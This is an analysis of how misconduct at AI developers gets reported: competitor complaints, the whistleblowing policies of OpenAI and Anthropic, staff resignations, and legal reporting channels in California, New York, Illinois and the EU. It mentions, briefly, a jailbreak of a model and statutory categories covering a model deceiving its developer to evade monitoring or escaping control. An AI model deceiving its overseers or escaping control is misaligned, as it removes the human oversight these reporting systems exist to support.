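The study found that owning shares had no significant effect on whether people exposed a fraud, although finance theory predicts that shareholders will watch a company closely because they lose money if it fails. Small shareholders have little information, and large ones can complain to managers privately or sell their shares. Short sellers, who gain from a company's troubles as a competitor might, exposed more than four times as many frauds as shareholders did.

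A source with money at stake can still be right. When Fortune was preparing its first critical article about Enron, Enron's chairman complained to the managing editor that the magazine was relying on a source who would profit if the shares fell. Enron went bankrupt later that year.

#### Fraud compared with AI safety

The argument about information applies to AI when the evidence is inside the company. If a developer hid a failed safety test, its employees would be most likely to reveal it, and a competitor would probably never know. But any skilled user can find a jailbreak in a commercially available model, so competitors will probably expose a larger share of jailbreaks than of frauds.

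The fraud study's figure for shareholders is a poor guide to Amazon, because most of those shareholders could read a company's accounts but could not test its product, whereas Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 themselves.

The study can't show how often a competitor's accusation is correct. The researchers removed weak lawsuits, which took out many of the false alarms. They could not establish whether the remaining cases involved fraud, gross negligence or just mistakes. The study also contains only frauds that somebody found, so it leaves out every competitor or employee who knew about a fraud and kept quiet. The abstract of the version Dyck and colleagues published in 2010 draws the same main conclusions.

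### Drug companies that report each other

Drug promotion is a closer match to the June case because competitors can examine the material themselves. In Britain and Sweden, the drug industry's trade associations write codes of practice for promotion and appoint bodies to enforce them. In Britain, a small panel of staff at the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) rules on each complaint, and either side can appeal to a board that includes industry executives, doctors and a patient representative. In Sweden, a physician rules on most complaints and a committee hears appeals.

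Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, counted the complaints that these bodies registered from 2004 to 2012.

| Who complained | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 243 (26%) | 255 (28%) |
| Health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7%) |
| Other individuals | 192 (21%) | 34 (4%) |
| National medicines regulator | 7 (1%) | 99 (11%) |
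| The enforcement body's own monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Other sources | 119 (13%) | 30 (3%) |
| Total | 933 | 916 |

Companies in both countries complained about each other more than twice a month on average, despite the risk of retaliation. That risk might keep AI developers from reporting each other.

#### How often the complaints succeeded

The Swedish bodies found a breach of the code in 536 cases, or 59% of the complaints. The British panel found breaches in 597 cases, but some British complaints turn into several cases, so dividing by the 933 complaints would overstate the success rate. The PMCPA's *2015 Annual report* reports breaches in 57% of cases in 2013, 55% in 2014 and 53% in 2015.

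All these rates cover complaints from all sources. Neither Zetterqvist and colleagues nor the PMCPA's annual figures show what share of company complaints succeeded, so we can't tell from them whether competitors are right more often than doctors. A researcher could work this out from the reports the PMCPA publishes on every completed case.

The study gives a partial breakdown of the most serious violations by complainant, and the results differ between the two countries. In Britain, health professionals, other individuals and the PMCPA's own director accounted for 87 of the 110 serious rulings. That leaves about 23, or 21%, for companies and everyone else, although companies alone had made 26% of the complaints. Competitors may have contributed to more of the serious rulings than this, because the director's cases included alleged breaches of earlier promises to stop a practice, and competitors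 may have spotted some of those. In Sweden, companies, the regulator and other organisations together made 42% of the complaints but accounted for about 52% of the serious rulings. This evidence doesn't clearly show that competitors' complaints were better or worse than other people's.

A case can also succeed when most of its allegations fail. According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, the panel found a breach in 58% of the cases it received in 2024, but in only 35% of the individual allegations. The two rates would give very different estimates of a competitor's reliability.

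#### What discourages weak complaints

A British or Swedish drug company normally has to try to settle a dispute with a competitor before it complains. Sweden lets companies skip this step when preventing further harm requires quick action. Amazon also spoke to Anthropic first, but no rule required it to give Anthropic time to respond.

A company also pays if its complaint fails, though doctors and members of the public do not. In 2025 the British charge was £5,000 per allegation for members of the trade association. Cases from 2024 contained almost six allegations on average, so a company that lost on every allegation in an average case would pay nearly £30,000 at the 2025 rate. Charging for each allegation gives companies a reason to leave out the weak ones.

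Drug companies in Britain have complained about each other much less in recent years. They made 48 of the 102 complaints in 1996, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK code more complaints from companies in 1996*. Their share was 22% in 2015 and, according to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2019*, about 11% in 2019. They brought two of the 130 cases that went ahead in 2023 and nine of 100 in 2025.

The reason for the decline is unclear. Companies may be settling more disputes privately, which leaves no public record, or they may have become more reluctant to provoke each other. Longer delays have probably also discouraged complaints. The average case took less than ten weeks in 2015, but cases from 2023 took about 60 weeks, by which time many advertising campaigns would be over. An AI company with an urgent warning would have even less reason to use such a slow procedure when it could phone an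 official.

#### Advertisements compared with jailbreaks

The drug industry's record shows that competitors will help check each other's products in public, and that many complaints in such a system are valid. This doesn't mean an AI company's warning about a competitor has a 50% or 60% chance of being justified, because the drug panels compare an advertisement with a written code. In June 2026, officials had no published rule on which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, and no standing panel heard from both sides. Officials also had to predict how attackers might use the flaw, whereas a drug panel can usually compare a claim with a published study or the terms of the medicine's approval.

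The consequences of a complaint differ even more. British drug companies together paid an average of €765,000 a year in charges between 2009 and 2012, about 0.005% of their sales. Zetterqvist and colleagues argue that such small charges did little to deter violations. A company that complained about a competitor's advertisement could hope to stop the advertisement, but not sales of the drug. The June order took Anthropic's main product off the market. The chance of doing that to a competitor could tempt companies to report much weaker cases, and a charge of £30,000 would not deter them.

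Swedish drug companies have to send in copies of much of their advertising, and the enforcement body checks it without waiting for a complaint. This monitoring led to 44 of the 101 serious rulings. The British body was also supposed to monitor advertising, but started only two cases that way in nine years. A government laboratory that routinely tested every leading AI developer's model could similarly find flaws that no competitor had a reason to report.

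### Competitor complaints in Canada and the EU

Competitors' complaints seem to have a much worse record in Canada. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* covers complaints under the code of Innovative Medicines Canada, a drug industry association. The association reported six complaints between 2012 and 2018, five of them from competitors, and upheld none. It has reported nothing about complaints since then.

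Five complaints is a small sample, but it is still surprising that all of them failed. If each had a 58% chance of success, the rate for British cases in 2024, all five would fail only about 1% of the time. Canadian companies may have brought poor complaints, or the association may have been reluctant to rule against its members. The one complaint from an individual failed too, so these results are not evidence that the association was especially hard on competitors.

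A separate Canadian body, the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board, received 42 complaints containing 114 allegations. It reports only the disputes that companies failed to settle themselves. A company that knows its advertisement is misleading can settle by withdrawing it, which keeps the complaint out of the statistics. Published success rates in Canada, Britain and Sweden may therefore understate how often competitors are right. Statistics on complaints about AI developers would have the same bias if developers quietly fixed the clearest flaws and officials heard only about the disputed ones.

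Competitors can also complain to a government regulator about advertising. Johnson & Johnson complained to Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, about Omega Pharma's television advertisement for Bronchostop, a herbal cough remedy. The MHRA's *Inaccurate TV advertising just one of the complaints upheld* (2015) listed the advertisement among the year's serious breaches. The regulator had licensed Bronchostop because of its traditional use, but the advertisement wrongly suggested that the remedy had been proven to work. Johnson & Johnson sold competing medicines, but the regulator could check the complaint against the terms of the licence.

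*The European Commission's Handling of Non-priority Antitrust Complaints* explains that the European Commission can choose which complaints to pursue, but if it rejects a formal one it has to give reasons, which the company that complained can challenge in court. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic had this right in June. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, wants to abolish the duty to give reasons. It argues that filing costs competitors very little, so they can use complaints strategically while the Commission uses scarce staff time to explain why it rejected the weak ones. The British charge for failed complaints would reduce that problem, but for AI it might also discourage a company from reporting a dangerous flaw that it was not yet sure about.

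## How AI companies' internal reporting channels are designed

In Dyck and colleagues' sample of large US frauds, employees exposed more cases than any other group outside senior management. Insiders also tend to tell their employer first. In 2021, three quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for reporting misconduct had first raised it inside their company, according to *AI Companies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that advises people who work for AI developers and want to report a danger.

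OpenAI publishes its internal reporting policy in full, and Anthropic publishes part of its own. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had not published theirs by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

### How the policies came about

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company. An employee who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, as Drew recounts in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. After the press exposed the agreements, OpenAI dropped the clause from future contracts and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. AIWI notes that Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing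 ones against people who raised safety concerns.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. Its signers wanted an end to these clauses and an anonymous way for current and former staff to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who went public, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. An anonymous hotline run by a company's own compliance staff meets only part of that request.

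In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements with workers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarised a Washington Post report. They said the agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and made workers give up their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted on the complaint.

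OpenAI published its first policy, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*, in October 2024. Reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI in any dispute with the person reporting. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called this a major conflict of interest.

No other frontier developer had published its policy by 30 July 2025, when AIWI began campaigning for them to do so, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). More than 35 people and organisations signed AIWI's appeal. Drew reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

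In November 2025, Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It published a partial policy in December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company for acting without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, since a California law requiring large developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel was about to take effect. On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a revised 13-page policy that refers to the same law.

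### What the policies promise

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers both ordinary misconduct and AI safety. Anthropic's published rules cover only breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The main promises to staff appear in the July 2026 version of that policy, and a separate document explains how to report.

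| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | In part; policies on other misconduct were not public in December 2025 | No, as of January 2026 |
| Who may use it? | Employees, interns, agents, contractors and others providing services; more groups in the EU | Staff; apparently also research partners and outside evaluators | Not disclosed |
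| Which concerns count? | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not disclosed |
| Can people report anonymously? | Yes, and OpenAI can reply without learning who they are | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Who investigates? | Compliance, employee relations or security staff for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns | The reporter can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive outside that officer's team | Not disclosed |
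| Does the board see reports? | Serious misconduct may go to the audit committee, and safety concerns to the safety committee "as appropriate" | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of confirmed breaches that pose a material safety risk | Not disclosed |
| What are the deadlines? | For misconduct, a target of two business days to acknowledge a report, and an update within 30 days; none for safety concerns | "Promptly", with no number of days in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not disclosed |
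| How does the company bar retaliation? | A ban, with penalties up to dismissal | A promise to protect reporters, and limits on agreements that bar criticism | Not disclosed |

Google DeepMind and Meta have told outsiders more about their channels than the last column shows. Both companies answered a Future of Life Institute survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing, but xAI did not.

#### Which concerns count

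OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is much broader than Anthropic's. An OpenAI employee can report weak testing, poor safeguards or a newly discovered ability in a model, even if nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for breaches of a policy that Anthropic can rewrite. In February 2026, the company weakened its commitment to pause development. An employee who thought the change was dangerous could not have reported it as a breach, because the new policy allowed it.

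Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy may also not cover hacking. The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but Anthropic assesses the risk of cyberattacks under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. An Anthropic engineer who had found the same jailbreak as Amazon therefore might not have been able to use that channel. The engineer could have used Anthropic's emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, or its general forum for safety suggestions, but the company describes neither as anonymous.

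In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that lets employees ask informally whether something counts as a breach before they file a report.

People can only report what they know about. Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance its unredacted reports on the risks of its models. Since July it has promised them to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. The company explained that it was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. The change is a reasonable security measure, but it may leave fewer people able to notice a breach.

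#### Who decides

OpenAI investigates misconduct to determine whether someone broke a law or a policy. When it reviews a safety concern, it considers the narrower question of whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. Under OpenAI's policy, this review is not a formal investigation.

The difference is reasonable because a compliance officer can establish whether an employee faked an invoice but probably can't judge whether a model is safe to release, and experts may disagree about that in good faith. The drawback is that a review can end by confirming that the executives who approved a launch had the authority to do so. There is also no deadline for answering an employee who reports a dangerous model, while one who reports a faked invoice can expect an update within 30 days.

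OpenAI's compliance team can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the advisory group. As long as they can override it, only the board committee can consider a complaint about those leaders independently, and the policy gives employees no direct route to that committee.

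Anthropic's board is better placed to notice a pattern, because it receives updates on reports that management rejected as well as those it confirmed. The weak point is that the Responsible Scaling Officer both approves releases and receives complaints that a release broke the rules, though staff can choose to report to another executive instead. As of December 2025, complaints about the officer's own conduct were to go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The current policy requires at least one recipient to be a board member. Since Amodei is on the board, Anthropic could follow the new rule without changing who receives these complaints.

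#### Protection from retaliation

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as repeatedly isolating an employee or singling them out for negative treatment. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a poor review after complaining would have to show that the review was not honest. The company may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after some kinds of investigation to ask about retaliation.

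OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and names the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that staff had to notify the company first. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees may also disclose the existence of any non-disparagement clause it offers them, which would prevent the secrecy that surrounded OpenAI's exit agreements.

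These promises may be hard to enforce. American technology companies can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and AIWI points out that an internal policy doesn't normally create legal rights by itself. OpenAI's policy also treats leaking to the media and taking company documents outside its computer systems as misconduct, unless the law protects the employee. An engineer may not know whether the law protects saving evidence for a regulator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The dismissals may have been unrelated to safety complaints, but they could still make colleagues more cautious about keeping evidence.

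AIWI also warns that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. This is partly because most people report internally first. If three quarters of all reporters did so, as the award recipients had, their risk of retaliation would be about six times that of the others. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe different groups. An employer also can't retaliate against someone for a report it doesn't know they made, so anonymity may matter more than whether the first report is internal.

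### Routes for investors, customers and rivals

None of the five companies has published an internal reporting route designed for investors, customers or rivals. OpenAI's policy covers "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". Taken literally, this phrase could include a cloud host such as Amazon, although most of the policy seems to be about individuals. In the EU, OpenAI extends its protections to shareholders and suppliers where the law requires it. The policy does not list customers or rivals as protected.

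Outsiders can report security flaws to Anthropic through a form or HackerOne, and users can report jailbreaks and other safety issues by email. A rival or an investor can use these routes on the same terms as anyone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises to take good-faith reports of vulnerabilities seriously and evaluate them promptly. An investor who suspected that Anthropic was ignoring its safety rules would have more difficulty, because none of these routes is meant for complaints about management. Anthropic also doesn't promise to tell its board about outsiders' reports, although it does promise this for staff reports of a breach.

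Meta pays outsiders for finding some flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, according to the Future of Life Institute. A rival's researchers might be able to use this program to report a technical flaw, but they couldn't use it to challenge a decision to release a model.

A large investor can usually phone an executive, and Amazon had no trouble telling Anthropic about the Fable 5 flaw. A written reporting procedure could still have set a deadline for Anthropic's reply. Smaller shareholders have to apply pressure in public. AIWI cites Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm that called on Google to have its whistleblowing policies reviewed.

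### Outside gradings

AIWI grades companies on how much they disclose, not on how well their channels work. At Level 0, a company discloses little except that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who is protected, how investigations work and how long they take. Level 2 requires evidence of results, such as the number of reports, how many people complained of retaliation and whether the people who made reports were satisfied.

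OpenAI has reached Level 1. AIWI's campaign page still lists Anthropic as unpublished, but its December 2025 article counts Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish a policy. No company has reached Level 2. Anthropic came closest when it informally shared some figures on the use of its channel during a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

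AIWI also assessed the content of OpenAI's policy. It had made 13 recommendations about the 2024 version and found that the new one addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the larger role for Compliance. But it found no appeal process, no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders and no commitment to report regularly to the board on how people use the channel. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so they may not have caused the changes.

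The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven experts reviewed nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Three of the four governance and accountability indicators cover whistleblowing: how transparent the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers the company's structure and mission. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

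| Company | Policy published, according to AIWI | Governance and accountability grade | Overall grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In part | B | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | No | C- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | No | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | No | F | F (0.65) |

The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so nobody can work out a separate whistleblowing grade from the results. That may explain why Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on governance even though AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive. Anthropic may have gained marks for its ownership structure, and OpenAI may have lost some for its record in 2024.

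Meta's result shows why a written policy is not enough. The index calls the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In 2025, for example, Meta won an arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her memoir criticising the company. An employee who knew about that order might reasonably distrust the policy.

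### The departures of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two safety-minded employees left frontier developers in the autumn of 2026 and criticised them in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years, and said AI labs were gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his social media posts. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He resigned before his equity vested, so he lost his stake in the company.

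David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October, writing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule. Bot Mutiny quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing as its systems become more capable. He cited the intrusion into Hugging Face. He repeated his criticism of the culture in an NPR interview, Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

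OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't fully answer Robinson, who objected to the company's method of improving its safeguards after something has gone wrong.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger's agreement makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone dissenter, although Anthropic's management may not share his view.

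It is unclear whether either man used his company's formal reporting channel, so their departures are weak evidence that the channels failed. Their main complaints were also poorly suited to those channels. Coxon objected to the race between AI companies, which doesn't breach Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. At least one senior colleague already agreed with him, so an anonymous report might have given the company little new information.

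Robinson's objection would count as a safety concern under OpenAI's broader definition. But OpenAI would only have had to check that the right people had made its launch decisions with enough information. OpenAI also tells staff in the policy that if a decision was well-intentioned, well-reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Robinson thought something was wrong with the way OpenAI made those decisions. Before he decided to leave, his work on launches gave him a chance to raise this in normal business discussions, which OpenAI recommends as the best place for most safety concerns.

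Coxon's financial sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his predictions are right. Both men were able to criticise their former employers openly, as the 2024 changes to exit agreements were meant to allow. Their resignations suggest that some experienced employees expect to achieve more by going public than by staying.

Two departures can't show how most staff behave. Employees have no reason to resign over a problem their manager fixes, and those who stay silent to keep a job or unvested shares don't appear in the news. To judge whether people rely on the channels, outsiders would need to know how many reports each company receives, how many it confirms and how many of the people who report leave within a year. Anthropic has promised its board quarterly updates on reports and their outcomes, so it could publish at least the first two figures with little extra work.

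## Reporting channels created by law, and who may use them

California and the EU legally protect some people who report an AI developer to the authorities, and Illinois will from January 2027. These protections are for individuals, usually the developer's own staff. A company that reports another company can sometimes use the same form, but it gets little protection from retaliation, and the authority is often free to ignore the report.

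### California

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Outsiders can't always tell which companies meet these conditions. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law in late January, and only OpenAI was known to exceed the revenue threshold.

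#### Protection for safety staff

The law protects a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish such an employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, or use a contract to prevent such reports.

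The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

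Anthropic's main argument about Fable 5 would not have helped Anthropic much under this definition. SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is already available in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model of this type. A developer therefore can't qualify for that exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers. A jailbreak that helps a human hacker may still fall outside the definition, because the law covers cyberattacks that the model carries out largely by itself.

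An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show only that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. The law offers no reward for reporting.

Developers above the revenue threshold must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Anyone who reports is entitled to a monthly update, which is more than OpenAI's written policy promises for safety concerns. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them.

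*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law overall but praises its requirement to tell employees about their rights. The law's biggest weakness is that it covers so few people. An earlier draft protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Engineers who don't work on safety have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of law but not those who report dangers that are still legal.

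#### Reports from the public

California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
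- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Amazon's finding fits none of these categories, because researchers had found a flaw that had not hurt anyone. According to the committee's analysis, legislators deliberately narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. The public route is therefore mainly useful after an accident, but a competitor testing a released model is more likely to find a problem before an accident happens.

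The office must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. It doesn't have to reply to whoever filed a report or decide by any deadline. It can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. As CalMatters noted, the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, which protects a developer from publicity over a mistaken accusation.

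The difference between reports the office must review and those it may review could favour rivals. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving their own models, but the duty to review covers reports "submitted by frontier developers" without specifying whose model they concern. Under a literal reading, which the legislature probably didn't intend, the office would have to review one frontier developer's report about another but could ignore the same report from a hospital or an investor.

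### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They use much of California's wording, including its four kinds of incident and its distinction between reports from developers and reports from the public.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives public reports? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
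| How soon must developers report their own incidents? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Does the AI law protect safety staff? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| When do official statistics begin? | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

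In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated changes that the legislature passed in 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revised text, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, has no section on whistleblowers. Legislators removed the one in the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law still protects employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A freelance tester may therefore have better protection in New York than in California, even though California's AI law mentions whistleblowers.

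Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* follows California's SB 53 on covered employees and anonymous internal reports. It also protects covered employees who report directly to the state emergency agency, whereas SB 53 does not list California's emergency office among the recipients of protected reports.

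The Illinois law gives employees less protection after a dismissal than California's does. It omits California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees, and its fines don't apply to retaliation. Employees will probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which, according to BillTrack50, SB 315 also amends to cover reports about AI. The new law's exemption of employee reports from freedom of information requests also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to Section 30, but the rules on those reports are in Section 20. A court would probably correct this, but until then there is some doubt about whether an outsider could obtain a report.

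#### What officials learn about the reporter

All three states require incident forms to cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. None requires the form to cover whether the reporter competes with the developer or owns part of it, although the agencies could add such a question.

New York and Illinois will collect some ownership information from the developers. A large developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it if it is privately held, but only owners with 50% or more if it is publicly traded. After its share sale in November, Anthropic therefore won't have to list Amazon's 14.6% stake. An official can still find the stake in the prospectus, but has to think to look there.

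### Three routes to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act lets companies complain about AI developers under published rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the products built on them. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but not the rules on complaints or whistleblowers.

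| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Can the reporter be anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or company | AI products that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream complaints channel | Businesses whose products contain a general-purpose model | Duties of the companies that provide such models | No |
| Whistleblower tool | Individuals with a professional connection to the provider | Both | Yes |

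#### Complaints by any person or company

SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024) expressly allows any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act to complain to the relevant authority. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to open a case. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the complainant needs no professional connection to the developer, so a rival may complain.

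Complaints about an AI product go to the AI Office if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the product and the model it runs on. This would normally include a chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model. The AI Office also handles complaints about systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most others.

The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is seriously limited for reporting a jailbreak because it doesn't accept complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. For the most capable models, those duties include assessing and reducing large-scale risks and keeping the model secure. A rival can use the form to complain that a chatbot breaks the rules for AI products, but not that the developer failed to control the model's ability to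 hack.

The AI Office gives each complaint a reference number and tells the sender if the matter is outside its remit. It may then demand information or inspect the developer's premises. A complaint from a national authority gets more attention, because the AI Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers. A rival might therefore do better to have a national authority pass on its concerns, provided the concerns are about an AI product and the authority finds them well founded.

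Before the AI Office decides that a product breaks the rules, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and explain what it may order. The developer also has a right to see much of the file. Anthropic had no comparable rights in June, when the export order took effect immediately. But this procedure is unlikely to stop an attack already under way.

#### Complaints by businesses that build on a model

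The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers the duties of model providers that the general form excludes. A downstream provider is a business whose AI system contains an AI model, such as a software company that builds a legal assistant on another company's model. To complain, it must explain why it qualifies, describe the facts and say which rule the model's provider broke. The Commission promises to examine the information but sets no deadline for a decision.

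Amazon would probably qualify if it sells an AI product in the EU that runs on an Anthropic model. Reselling the model through Bedrock might not be enough, because Amazon's customers build the products themselves.

The definition of "downstream provider" may also cover rivals. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, a company counts as a downstream provider even if it made the model inside its own product. OpenAI, for example, builds ChatGPT on its own models. The complaint must identify the provider of the model "concerned", but the Article doesn't require the complainant to use that model. Read literally, it would allow OpenAI to complain about Anthropic. The AI Office could reasonably reject this reading, since the channel seems intended for customers. If it accepted the reading, frontier developers would have a formal way to report each other's failures to control dangerous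 models.

A customer may hesitate to use the channel for commercial reasons. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the customer must give its name, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused company may gain access to the file. A small business that complains could lose its supplier, and the AI Act's complaint rules do nothing to prevent that.

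#### The whistleblower tool

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* takes reports about both models and AI products. People can send documents anonymously, then use a secure inbox to answer questions without revealing who they are.

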